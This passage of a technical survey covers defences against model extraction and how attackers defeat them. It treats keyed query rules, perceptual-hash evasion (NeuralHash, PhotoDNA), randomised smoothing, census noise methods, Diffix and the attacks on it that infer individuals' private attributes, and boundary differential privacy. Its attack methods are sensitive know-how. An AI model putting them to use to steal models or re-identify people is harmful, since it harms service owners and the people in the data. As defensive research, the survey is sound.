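Suppose a rule treats any two 28 × 28 digit images alike if they are within r = 2.8 of each other, the length of one JBDA step. Let x and y be any two digit images, such as a 3 and a 7.

1. For any t between 0 and 1, the blend (1 − t)x + ty is also a valid image, since every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
2. Two such images are at most √784 = 28 apart, so ten equal steps along the blend, each no longer than 2.8, lead from x to y.
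3. By assumption, the value can't change during any of these steps.
4. Therefore f(x) = f(y).

Since x and y could be any images, the rule gives every image the same value, so it would have to alter all answers or none. With r = 0.01 the path takes 2,800 steps instead of ten, but the conclusion is the same.

The argument works for any connected space of inputs, meaning one that isn't split into separate pieces. If a rule gave value v to some inputs and other values to the rest, every input in one group would be more than r from every input in the other, so the space would be split into pieces with a gap between them. Ordinary image files have tiny gaps between them because they store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255. But changing one pixel by one level at a time can turn any image into any other, so the rule must still give every image the same value if r is at least 1/255. With a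 smaller r, the rule would cover only exact repeats.

If a defence changes the labels of some but not all images in a connected region that the target model labels "cat", then two nearly identical images somewhere in that region will get different labels. The defender can hide the edge between altered and unaltered answers by placing it along a class boundary, where a change of label looks natural, but must then alter every answer in the region or none.

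Natural photographs may well form separate clusters, and a rule could keep all its edges in the empty space between them. This would help honest clients, who send photographs, but would do less against attackers, who can send blends, noise or inputs made by seed augmentation.

### How often a small change crosses an edge

The proof shows that edges exist, but not how easily an attacker will hit one. This is easy to calculate for a simple rule that represents each input as d numbers, divides the space into cubic cells of width w, and maps each input x to f(x), the cell that contains it. The defender shifts the grid by a secret random amount in each dimension. The attacker then probes by moving x a distance s, smaller than w, in every dimension.

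In one dimension, x is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell, so the step crosses a grid line with probability s/w. The shifts are independent, so the probe stays in its cell with probability (1 − s/w)^d. The chance that it crosses at least one line is

P = 1 − (1 − s/w)^d

With s/w = 0.01, the chance that a probe lands in a different grid cell is 1% for d = 1, 9.6% for d = 10 and about 63% for d = 100. It is 99.96% for a digit image with 784 pixels, so a grid on raw pixels would give nearly every probe a fresh decision.

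Wider cells don't solve the problem. To limit crossings to 1% for a JBDA step of 0.1 per pixel, the cells would have to be about 7,800 wide, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. There would then be a 90% chance that a single cell contained every possible digit image.

Defenders therefore reduce the image to a compact representation first. Szyller and colleagues use 100 features, with medians computed from 5,000 training images. If the features moved independently, keeping all 100 bits unchanged for 93% of probes would require each feature to cross its median in only 0.07% of probes. A trained network responds little to small changes in the pixels, so it reduces s/w as well as d.

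The arrangement of the cells matters too. *Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2023) studies it for another purpose, which is to make most runs of a randomized algorithm agree by rounding their slightly different estimates. Every rounding rule divides the space into cells, one for each rounded value. A division is called (k, ε)-secluded if a box that extends ε in every direction around any point touches at most k cells.

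A guarantee for every change up to ε would require k = 1. Earlier work had shown that if no cell is more than one unit across, k must be at least d + 1, however small ε is. Vander Woude and colleagues prove that k must also be at least (1 + 2ε)^d. For 100 dimensions and cells one unit wide, these results give:

| Arrangement of cells | ε | Most cells a box can touch | Lower limit for any arrangement |
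|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cubic grid | 0.5 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Combination of ten-dimensional arrangements | 0.05 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 13,781 |
| Cubes offset somewhat like bricks | 0.005 | 101 | 101 |

Offsetting the cubes limits how many new decisions an attacker can collect around one image, but it doesn't make a step less likely to cross into another cube. If a step moves a random point in a cube of width w by s along each of d dimensions, the point stays in the cube with probability (1 − s/w)^d, however the neighbouring cubes are arranged.

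### What a secret key hides

The grid calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know where the lines are. An attacker who did know could find the shortest way across one. In 100 dimensions, the nearest line is on average only 0.5% of a cell width away, and reaching it means changing only one of the 100 numbers. Without knowing where the lines are, an attacker who took a step of that size in one dimension would cross a line only once in 200 tries.

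DAWN's key hides which bit strings lead to altered answers, but not the edges between strings, which depend on the features and their medians. Szyller and colleagues argue that the attacker can't compute the features without the target model. That is true at the start of an attack, but a good substitute model might develop similar features, which would let the attacker roughly locate the edges. AMAO's pHash is public, so an attacker can compute it exactly.

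A defender who keeps the grid's edges secret also has to keep them fixed. Shifting the grid randomly for every query would stop the attacker from learning where the edges are, but the same image could then get different answers.

### When a rule groups similar inputs too well

A rule that recognised every descendant of a seed would have a different weakness, because DAWN would then have a roughly 65% chance of marking none of the 100 families in the MNIST-5L attack.

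The expected number of altered answers is 109 whether or not each family shares a decision, but sharing makes the actual number far less predictable. With separate decisions, it will nearly always be between 80 and 140. With shared decisions, it will usually be zero, but about 28% of the time it will be 256 (one whole family), and about 7% of the time 512 or more. To reduce the chance of an unmarked copy to 1%, the defender would have to alter about 4.5% of everyone's answers, more than ten times as many as before.

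This calculation is idealised because it assumes that no family splits and no two families share a value. If each family split into ten groups with separate decisions, the chance of an unmarked copy would fall to about 1.4%. But every split also creates an edge inside a family, where the attacker can compare a parent with its child with no extra effort.

### Judging closeness from two hashes

A rule can also work without giving similar inputs the same value. AMAO, for example, compares each new hash with the recorded ones. The blending argument doesn't rule this out, because two inputs linked by a chain of close pairs need not be close to each other. Each blend of the 3 and the 7 is close to the next, but the 3 is not close to the 7.

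Cryptographers have designed hashes for this kind of comparison that resist deliberate attack. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, a 2021 paper, describes them as a pair of functions. The function h compresses an input, and Eval takes two compressed inputs and decides whether the originals have some property P, such as differing in fewer than t bits. The pair is adversarially robust if nobody with realistic computing power can find inputs x₀ and x₁ for which

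P(x₀, x₁) ≠ Eval( h(x₀), h(x₁) )

This has to hold even though the attacker knows both functions, so such a hash, unlike the secret grid, keeps working when the attacker knows everything about it.

The constructions so far suit only some kinds of probes. Fleischhacker and Simkin's produces hashes whose length grows with t × λ, where λ is a security setting, typically 128. This is efficient against someone who changes a single pixel. But a JBDA step changes nearly all 784 pixels of a digit, so t would have to be at least 784 and the hash would have roughly 100,000 bits, while the image has only 6,272. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes another construction, in which the hash's length is proportional to the input's.

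The ℓ₁ distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, would measure a JBDA step better than a count of changed bits. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) presents the first property-preserving hash for an asymmetric version of this distance, as a defence against adversarial inputs. The hash resists only one of the two possible kinds of error. The paper leaves robust hashes for the exact ℓ₁ distance and for straight-line distance as open problems.

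Even with a perfect hash of this kind, AMAO would treat some similar queries differently. A query that differs from a recorded one by t − 1 bits would get the recorded false answer, while one that differs by t bits might get the true one. These distances also don't measure how alike two pictures look. A photograph rotated by a few degrees differs from the original in most of its pixels.

### Attacks on hashes in use

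Perceptual hashes have had more adversarial testing than the rules in DAWN, EDM or AMAO, because technology companies use them to find known illegal images. Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 for client-side scanning, in which a user's device checks pictures before uploading them. A neural network turns each picture into 128 numbers, which are treated as a point in space. Each of 96 flat cuts through that space sets one bit of the hash, depending on which side of the cut the point falls.

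Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and attacked it with 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They computed how each pixel affected the hash bits and used this to adjust the picture until at least one bit flipped. This worked for every picture, took about five steps on average, and made changes that people could hardly see. When they limited the attack to a few pixels, it worked for 98.2% of pictures and changed an average of 21.5 of the 129,600 pixels.

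Flipping one bit is enough to defeat a keyed rule. A record that tolerates some differences is only slightly harder to escape for an attacker who has the network. Struppek and colleagues could flip more than half of the bits in every picture's hash, and the altered pictures still looked much like the originals.

Ordinary editing also changes NeuralHash's output. Across 1.28 million pictures, rotating by one degree changed more than 5% of the bits on average, and mirroring changed 29%. Moderate JPEG compression changed only about 2%, but if each of the 96 bits changed independently at that rate, only 14% of compressed pictures would keep the same hash. NeuralHash would therefore be a poor mapping function for a keyed rule, even without an attacker.

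In another experiment, Struppek and colleagues altered pictures to give them the same hash as an unrelated picture, and succeeded about 91% of the time. An attacker who knows the hash function could use this method to check an answer they doubt, a probe that none of the defences' designers tested. The attacker takes a picture whose correct label is obvious and alters it until its hash matches that of the doubtful query. If the service then mislabels the obvious picture, it probably altered the doubtful answer too. The attacker doesn't need to compare two uncertain answers, and class boundaries near the doubtful query don't matter.

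### Attackers who cannot see inside the hash

An attacker who can only query a prediction service is in a weaker position than one who has a copy of the network, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, found that NeuralHash behaves almost like a weighted sum, and used this to evade it without examining its internals. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) reports a black-box attack that worked on more than 99.9% of images while preserving their content. It estimates that loosening the matching threshold enough to make the attack harder would probably cause more than a billion images to be wrongly flagged every day.

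By contrast, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that NeuralHash, Facebook's PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA resisted black-box evasion well. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on eight hashes. Its black-box attacker could make up to 1,500 queries and saw how far the hash had moved after each one. Success rates ranged from zero for two hashes to 73% for SSCD, the copy detector that *MONET* uses, with NeuralHash at 35%.

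The number of queries and the size of the permitted changes probably explain much of the disagreement. A client of DAWN or AMAO gets even less feedback, since the service returns only a label or probabilities, not a distance between hashes. A rule that stays secret is therefore in less danger than the near-perfect success rates suggest.

Keeping a hash secret may not protect it for long, though, because a change to a picture that works against one hash often works against others. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, calls these attacks highly transferable. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a single method for attacking many perceptual hashes. An attacker could use such a method on a public hash and try the resulting pictures on a secret one.

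Training a hash against attacks has had limited success. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* presents DinoHash, a hash trained this way, and reports that attacks on rival hashes succeeded almost every time. When Sun and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of DinoHash, the attack always succeeded. But even the tightest limit they set allowed changes equivalent to moving every colour value by about 11 brightness levels out of 255, so their result is weak evidence about attacks that make smaller changes.

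The newest studies also find problems with unaltered pictures. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) looked for pictures of different people with the same NeuralHash. With an ideal 96-bit hash, finding a match should take about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) pictures. They found several matches after 2¹⁶ (65,536) photographs of faces. For PhotoDNA, which has 1,152-bit hashes, they found near-matches after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 pictures. Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results.

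For a defence like AMAO, a few exact matches among the two billion possible pairs of 65,536 pictures would do little harm. The result matters more when defenders choose a matching limit. A face-recognition service receives only faces, and their hashes differ far less than the number of bits suggests. A limit that looks safe on mixed photographs could therefore give many honest clients somebody else's false answer.

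Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, derived a mathematical description that reproduces PhotoDNA's output on a large set of test images. With it, they could evade the hash or force matches nearly every time, within seconds or minutes on a laptop. PhotoDNA had been in use for more than ten years without a published description, so hiding the design only delayed the attack. They also found that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so two pictures with very different colours can have exactly the same hash.

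### What certified robustness adds

A failed attack doesn't prove that other attacks will fail. Certified robustness means having a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the decision for a particular input. This is compatible with the edge argument because the proof covers only inputs that are far enough from an edge, and the defender can calculate which inputs these are.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CERTPHASH*, trained the first perceptual hash with such proofs. When each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels, they proved that 100% of test pictures would still match their originals and that 95% could not be forced to match other pictures. With ordinary training against attacks, they could prove this for only 0.01% and 0%, respectively.

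Yang and colleagues note that the two goals conflict, since the hash has to stay the same for altered copies of a picture but differ between unrelated pictures. Sun and colleagues later tested two of these hashes, counting pictures as a match if no more than 20% of the bits differed. At that threshold, one hash, trained to imitate PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures they tried. Even so, an attacker who knew the hash could make a picture stop matching its original 94.7% of the time, averaged over three sizes of permitted change.

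Randomised smoothing can certify an existing hash without retraining it. The defender adds random noise to a picture many times, makes the decision for each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. If at least a share p of noisy copies gives the winning decision, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. In the worst case, the edge is flat. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the near side of a flat edge, the edge is 1.28σ away, and the picture has to move that far before the vote is tied.

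Sun and colleagues smooth the comparison between a stored picture and a new one, using σ = 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They make 100 noisy comparisons to reach a decision and another 5,000 to certify it. The average certified radius is about 0.3 for all eight hashes, and exactly 0.2993 for seven of them. This value repeats because it is the largest radius that 5,000 comparisons can certify. Even if all of them agree, they show only that p is at least 0.9986 at the chosen 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 0.2993. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 0.36.

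A radius of 0.3 is tiny for pictures with 786,432 colour values each. An attacker can change about 5,800 of those values by one brightness level each and stay within it. A JBDA step that changes every value by 0.1 has a length of 89, about 300 times the certified radius. The certificate doesn't cover rotation or cropping.

The smoothed hashes resisted much larger changes in practice, but mainly because Sun and colleagues also altered each stored picture before publication, so that attackers would start from a version harder to disguise. With both measures, the success rate of an attacker who knew everything about the system fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. With smoothing alone, it fell to 43.8%, and the black-box attacker's rate barely changed, from 20.6% to 18.0%. A prediction service could use the smoothing but could not alter the pictures in advance, because its clients supply them.

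Smoothing also lowers accuracy and adds computing time. Noise hides detail that distinguishes one picture from another, and a larger radius requires more noise. In Sun and colleagues' full system, SSCD failed to recognise 23.6% of pictures after ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation, compared with 0.5% before. Running EDM's small hash network once adds about 2.5% to the work of answering a CIFAR-10 query. A hundred runs would add 250%, and certifying each decision with 5,000 more would bring the total to over 100 times the original work.

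Altering answers only for inputs with a certificate, which are safely away from any edge, would not solve the edge problem. These inputs form a region with its own boundary, and the defender would treat two nearly identical inputs on either side of that boundary differently.

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) adds the noise to a model's weights instead of its inputs, and proves that a watermark survives any change to the weights up to a certain distance. This protects against a thief who obtains the model and edits it, but the guarantee doesn't cover model extraction, where the attacker trains new weights on the service's answers.

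Smoothing can produce different answers to the same query. Sun and colleagues draw fresh noise for every comparison. If 55% of noisy copies lead to one decision, a majority vote over 100 copies will go the other way about 15% of the time, so an attacker could send the same picture several times and see the answer change. The defender can prevent this by computing the noise from a secret key and the picture, so that a repeated query always gets the same noise.

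## Keeping random noise fixed: published statistics and a private prediction layer

A defender who computes noise from a secret key and the query blocks the simplest attack on random answers, which is to ask again. Suppose a service reports a number and adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 10 each time. The average of n answers to the same question has noise with a standard deviation of

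σ / √n

If each answer gets fresh, independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the average is 10/√100 = 1 after 100 repeats and 0.1 after 10,000. If the noise is fixed for each question, the attacker gets the same wrong number every time, and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

Statistical offices face this problem when they let people build their own tables from census data. Their users can request the same information in many ways, so their experience shows how much protection fixed noise can give.

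### Noise that depends on the people in the count

The Australian Bureau of Statistics developed the cell-key method to stop users from getting round the noise by requesting the same table repeatedly (*On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy*, 2023). The Office for National Statistics used it for the 2021 census of England and Wales. The method works in three steps.

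1. The office gives each person's record a random number, the record key, which never changes.
2. For each cell of a table, which counts the people who fit some description, the office adds up their record keys to get a cell key.
3. The office looks up the count and the cell key in a prepared list, which gives the noise to add.

Suppose a cell contains three people with record keys 40, 200 and 91, and sums wrap round at 256. The keys add up to 331, so the cell key is 331 − 256 = 75. If the list gives +1 for a count of 3 with key 75, the table shows 4. Any other table that counts the same three people also shows 4, however it describes them, so rewording a question can't produce new noise unless it changes who is counted.

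An attacker can still compare two groups that differ by one person. If one table counts villagers aged 16 to 64 and another counts those aged 16 to 65, subtracting the first count from the second should give the number of 65-year-olds. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP215 Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that the extra person changes the cell key, so the difference contains two separate pieces of noise. But the Office for National Statistics changes only about 14% of the counts in a typical table, and at that rate about 74% of such differences would contain no noise (0.86²). An attacker couldn't be sure that any single difference was correct, but most would be. For further protection, the office also swapped the recorded locations of 7% to 10% of households with those of similar households, nearly always in the same district.

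Attackers can also get around fixed noise by averaging totals from different tables. A town's population is the sum of its men and women, and also of its renters and owners, and each split uses different cells with different noise. The Office for National Statistics warns users that totals from different tables may disagree. If 14% of cells are wrong by exactly one, the standard deviation is about 0.53 for a total from one two-way split and about 0.12 for the average over 20 independent splits. Rounding that average to the nearest whole number would almost always give the exact count.

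*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) presents an averaging attack on the method behind TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool. The researchers tested the attack on a synthetic dataset, for ethical reasons, and recovered even low counts. They add that nobody knows exactly how many queries are safe when the noise doesn't depend on the number of queries.

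### Diffix: noise tied to the question and the result

Diffix is a commercial system from the German company Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It sits between an analyst and a database of personal records, and its makers said it could safely answer an unlimited number of questions. Each question combines conditions, such as "age = 37 and postcode = 48828". For a question Q with h conditions C₁ to C_h, Diffix returns

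true count + Σ static[Cᵢ] + Σ dynamic_Q[Cᵢ]

Each term in the two sums is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Diffix computes the static noise from a secret value and the text of the condition, so "age = 37" always contributes the same amount. The dynamic noise also depends on which people satisfy the whole question. According to the makers' paper *Diffix-Birch* (2018), static noise defends against averaging, and dynamic noise defends against comparing slightly different groups. Diffix also suppresses counts below a threshold of roughly four, so nobody can ask directly about one person.

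Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, showed that the dynamic noise itself gives away private facts. Suppose the attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in postcode 48828 and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks two questions:

- How many people in 48828 do not have HIV?
- How many people in 48828 who are not 37 do not have HIV?

If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the two groups are identical. Diffix adds the same noise to both answers for the conditions the questions share, and subtracting one answer from the other cancels it. Only the two pieces of noise for "not 37" remain, so the difference has mean 0 and variance 2. If Bob does not have HIV, the groups differ by one person, so none of the dynamic noise cancels. The difference has mean 1 and variance 2k + 2, where k is the number of facts the attacker knows about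 Bob. Here k = 2, so the variance is 6. The paper's worked example gives 4, which doesn't fit its formula.

One pair of questions gives weak evidence, but the attacker can leave out each known fact in turn and also ask about people who do have HIV. With k known facts, this gives up to 2k differences from 4k questions. With five known facts, the attack was about 90% accurate on an artificial dataset designed to suit it. On four more realistic datasets it was 64% to 69% accurate, mainly because Diffix suppressed many of the small counts.

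A second attack, which Gadotti and colleagues call cloning, adds conditions that don't change who is counted. Anyone aged 37 is also not 15, so adding "age ≠ 15" leaves the group unchanged but brings in new noise. The attacker asks a pair of questions like the ones above with "age ≠ 15", then again with "age ≠ 16", and so on, and checks whether the difference between the two answers varies from pair to pair. If Bob has HIV, the new noise cancels within each pair, so the difference stays the same apart from rounding. If he doesn't, the difference varies.

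Gadotti and colleagues built their own copy of Diffix from its published description and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen people in each dataset, with these results:

| Dataset | Facts known about each person | Accuracy on people the attack judged vulnerable | Secrets found among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, 30,162 records | 10 | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Credit applications, 690 records | 15 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
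| US census, 199,523 records | 40 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Simulated phone records, 2 million | 6 | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The attack worked equally well on the first dataset after the researchers replaced the secrets with random values, so it does not depend on guessing the secret from the known facts. It took a median of 304 questions per person. A version that used at most 32 was 91.7% accurate but covered only 55.4% of people. A limit on the number of questions would therefore have to be very strict to help.

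Aircloak acknowledged the first attack but replied, based on an analysis of public datasets, that the conditions for it were "so rare as to be practically non-existent", according to an account of the dispute by Imperial College London, where the attackers worked. The reply has some force against the first attack, which needs a person whom the known facts identify uniquely and groups large enough to avoid suppression. It has much less force against the later cloning attack, in which the attacker checks that the necessary conditions hold before guessing. Aircloak then proposed a fix, which the attackers thought might stop both attacks but could open new weaknesses because it added another measure that depended on the data. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that makes the cloning attack impossible by allowing fewer kinds of question, so analysts can no longer write the query conditions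 it needs.

A prediction service can leak information about its model if the noise depends on something about the model that the client can't see. A keyed hash of the raw image depends only on the key and an image the client already has, so a change in the noise reveals nothing about the target model. DAWN's mapping function, however, uses the model's hidden features, so when a near-copy of an image gets different treatment, the attacker learns that at least one feature has crossed its median.

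### Putting a limit on the total

Fixed noise does not limit what an attacker can learn from many different questions. Gadotti and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Dinur and a colleague, which shows that an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost all of a database of n people if the noise on every answer is much smaller than √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, far more than the noise in a typical census table.

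Differential privacy is a mathematical promise that does set a limit. A randomised procedure A satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any possible output t,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[A(D) = t] / Pr[A(D′) = t] ≤ e^ε

The number ε is called the privacy budget. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any output by at most about 10%. Budgets add up over several answers. Ten answers at 0.1 each use at most 1 in total, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 2.7. A hundred answers use at most 10, which allows a factor of 22,000 and leaves almost no privacy guarantee. The budget already accounts for attackers who average repeated answers, because each fresh answer to the same question uses up more of it. The defender has to stop answering, or add more noise, before the total gets too high.

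### Random answers near the decision boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) adapts this idea to model extraction. Its boundary differentially private layer processes a classifier's answers before clients see them, and protects the position of the decision boundary instead of a person's record. Attackers who want an accurate copy tend to send queries close to the boundary, so the layer randomises only the answers to queries within a distance Δ of it.

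A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so the layer tests each query by moving one feature at a time up and down by Δ and checking whether the model's label changes. If any move flips the label, the query is in the zone. With 113 features, this can take 226 extra runs of the model for one query.

For a model with two classes, such as "edible" and "poisonous", the layer gives the true label to a query in the zone with probability

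p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and the other label otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, p is about 0.535, so the layer gives the wrong label 46.5% of the time. Even with ε = 0.64, the largest value they tried, 22% of the answers in the zone are wrong.

The formal guarantee concerns pairs of queries. If y₁ and y₂ are the true labels of any two queries in the zone, and A(y₁) and A(y₂) are the answers the client receives, then

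e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.01, two matching answers make it 50.25% likely that the true labels match. The proof assumes that a match and a mismatch are equally likely beforehand, which is not true of two near-copies. The guarantee limits how much an attacker can learn from a pair of answers beyond what the attacker already believed.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on models that classify mushrooms and predict incomes from census records. The attacker used up to 20,000 queries, searching along lines between pairs with opposite labels to find where the label changed. With Δ = 1/8 on features scaled from −1 to 1, the layer reduced the agreement between copy and target on queries in the zone by up to 12 percentage points. Random flips spread over all queries, at a rate that gave the same overall protection, left agreement in the zone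 5 to 7 points higher than the layer did. The width of the zone mattered more than ε, which changed the results by at most 4 points.

This protection gives honest clients some wrong answers. In three of the four tests, over 80% of all answers remained true. But if 20% of answers are wrong and the layer flips 46.5% of those in the zone, about 43% of queries must be in the zone. Their answers are little better than a coin toss, so someone who asks about a borderline mushroom would be better off with no answer.

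The effect was smaller on image classifiers. Zheng, Ye and colleagues, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, extended the layer to many classes by choosing between the true class and the one across the nearest boundary. This reduced the copy's agreement with the target by 1.5 points when the attacker sent randomly chosen images. When the attacker chose images near the boundary, it reduced agreement by 4 points for digits and 2.7 for CIFAR-10. They suggest the test for whether an input is in the zone may be unreliable for inputs with thousands of features, and propose running it on a middle layer of the network instead.

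### Repeated queries and near-copies

The layer stores each randomised answer and returns it if the same query arrives again, from any client. An attacker who repeats a query exactly therefore learns nothing new.

This store matters for the duplicate-query attack that Yan, Li and colleagues presented in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020). They needed only one more distinct query than the model has features. They doubled the number of repeats until the averages were precise enough to solve for the model's parameters or, for more complex models, to train a copy. Their copies of models behind the boundary layer were over 80% accurate on all four datasets, nearly matching copies of unprotected models. However, they describe a layer that draws new noise for every query and never mention the store. *Recent Advances of Differential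 Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, accordingly describes the layer as vulnerable to a later extraction attack when it runs without caching.

But the store matches only exact repeats. If the attacker changes one feature by a thousandth, the layer makes a new random choice. Suppose the attacker sends many nearly identical queries from the same side of the boundary and takes a majority vote of the answers. With ε = 0.01, the vote gives the true label about 76% of the time for 101 queries and about 99% for 1,001. Zheng and colleagues write that attackers cannot find the boundary within the zone, however many queries they send. Their guarantee for pairs of answers doesn't establish this. Their evidence is that the copied models stopped improving by 20,000 queries, but that attack did not average the answers to nearly identical queries.

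As with Diffix, the attacker can also use the pattern of the noise to find what it was meant to hide, in this case the boundary, without learning any true labels inside the zone. Two near-copies in the zone get different answers half the time, while near-copies outside it always get the same answer. Ten near-copies are enough to tell the two cases apart more than 99% of the time. An attacker can therefore search for each edge of the zone by testing ten near-copies at a time along a line straight across the boundary. If each search takes ten steps, finding both edges takes roughly 200 queries. The boundary is halfway between them, because the zone extends equally far on each side.

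The journal version describes an alternative where the noise fades gradually with distance, so the zone has no sharp edge for an attacker to find. This alternative also reduced agreement by up to 4 more points on the simpler models. An attacker's majority vote over the answers to near-copies of a query would still work. To prevent that, the layer would have to give near-copies the same random answer, but any rule for grouping them also has edges.

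### What a budget buys

Yan and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to set a total budget and spend it across all the answers. Their system estimates how much each client has learned by measuring how closely the queries and answers so far correlate with the model's training data. For query i, it then sets

εᵢ = √( p · (L_t − Lᵢ) ), with p = 9ε² / (4L_t³)

where Lᵢ is the estimated leakage so far, L_t is the most the defender will tolerate, and ε is the budget that remains. (This p is a scaling factor, not a probability.) Early answers get little noise. As Lᵢ approaches L_t, εᵢ falls to zero and the answers in the zone become pure coin tosses.

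With a fixed ε of 0.01 per answer, increasing the number of near-copies from 101 to 1,001 raised the majority vote's accuracy from 76% to 99%. If the defender divides a total ε of 1 evenly among the near-copies, each answer becomes noisier as their number grows, and the vote's accuracy stays at about 76% whether the attacker sends a hundred or a million. The defender doesn't need to recognise which queries are similar, because every answer counts towards the total. Fixed noise, by contrast, gives this protection only for queries that the rule treats as the same.

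In Yan and colleagues' tests, the total budget kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, while random guessing between two classes would give 50%. After 20,000 queries, the service's own accuracy ranged from about 84% with a small budget to about 96% with a large one. They concede that their system mainly slows the attack and works less well on models with many features.

The defender must also decide whose queries share a budget. If each account has its own budget of 1, an attacker with ten accounts can combine their answers and get the vote back up to 99%. If all clients share one budget, honest customers use it up too. A total budget of 1 spread over 20,000 queries in the zone would make each answer wrong 49.8% of the time. That is hardly worse than the original design, whose answers near the boundary were already almost useless because they were wrong 46.5% of the time.

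## Defences that are a single fixed function, and attempts to undo them

DAWN, EDM and the boundary layer all make a separate decision for each query or group of queries, so an attacker can look for near-copies that get different decisions. A defender can avoid this by running the whole service as one fixed function whose output changes gradually with the input. The function may give wrong answers by design, but an image and its near-copy get nearly the same wrong answer. Exact repeats get the same answer regardless of which account sends them or in what order, and the defender needs no record of past queries.

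Every useful rule that sorts inputs into groups has edges, as the blend from a 3 to a 7 showed. A function whose values can drift doesn't need them. It can satisfy

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where g(x) is the list of probabilities the service returns and L is a fixed number, the Lipschitz constant. Each small step from the 3 to the 7 then changes the probabilities a little, until the last answer has nothing in common with the first. The top class still has to change somewhere along the way, but it does so where two classes have equal probabilities, as at a natural boundary. A large L weakens the promise, because a steep enough slope looks like a jump.

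### Blending in a misleading model

An early design of this kind came in 2020 from Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. Their service has two models. The target model f gives true answers, while a second model f̂ learns to give the correct class as little probability as possible. The service returns a mixture:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

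Here y_max is the target model's highest probability for x, which is used to measure how familiar the input is. The two models have equal weight when y_max equals the threshold τ, and ν sets how quickly the weight shifts. To make the measure more reliable, the defender also trains f to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given unrelated pictures.

The formula is continuous, but Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so the share of misinformation rises from 1% to 99% as the target model's confidence falls by less than one percentage point. With τ = 0.7, an image with confidence 0.71 gets an almost entirely true answer, while a near-copy with confidence 0.69 gets an almost entirely false one. An attacker who sends near-copies can find this threshold much as in the earlier defences.

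A gentler slope would hide the edge but weaken the defence. With ν = 10, the share of misinformation would be 5% at confidence 0.99, 38% at 0.75 and 88% at 0.50. Confident answers to honest clients would be slightly wrong, and many of the attacker's moderately unfamiliar images would keep their true top class.

Under Adaptive Misinformation, a KnockoffNets attacker's copy of the flower classifier reached only 14.3% accuracy. The copy reached 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that perturbs every answer to misdirect the copy's training. Both defences were set at a level that lowered the service's accuracy for honest clients from 98.2% to about 91%. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that, at milder settings, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing the service's by less than 0.5%.

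The comparison also shows why the defence uses a separately trained misleading model. Even when Prediction Poisoning was strong enough to make every answer from the service wrong, copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still close to 50% accurate, because the false answers were correlated with the true ones and a copy could learn from them.

An attacker might keep only the confident answers, assuming that these come from the target model. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the two models so that their confidence looks alike. They also argue that such an attacker would need far more queries, because the target model answers few of the attacker's queries, but they tested neither the adjustment nor this claim.

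### Dropping the assumption of unfamiliar inputs

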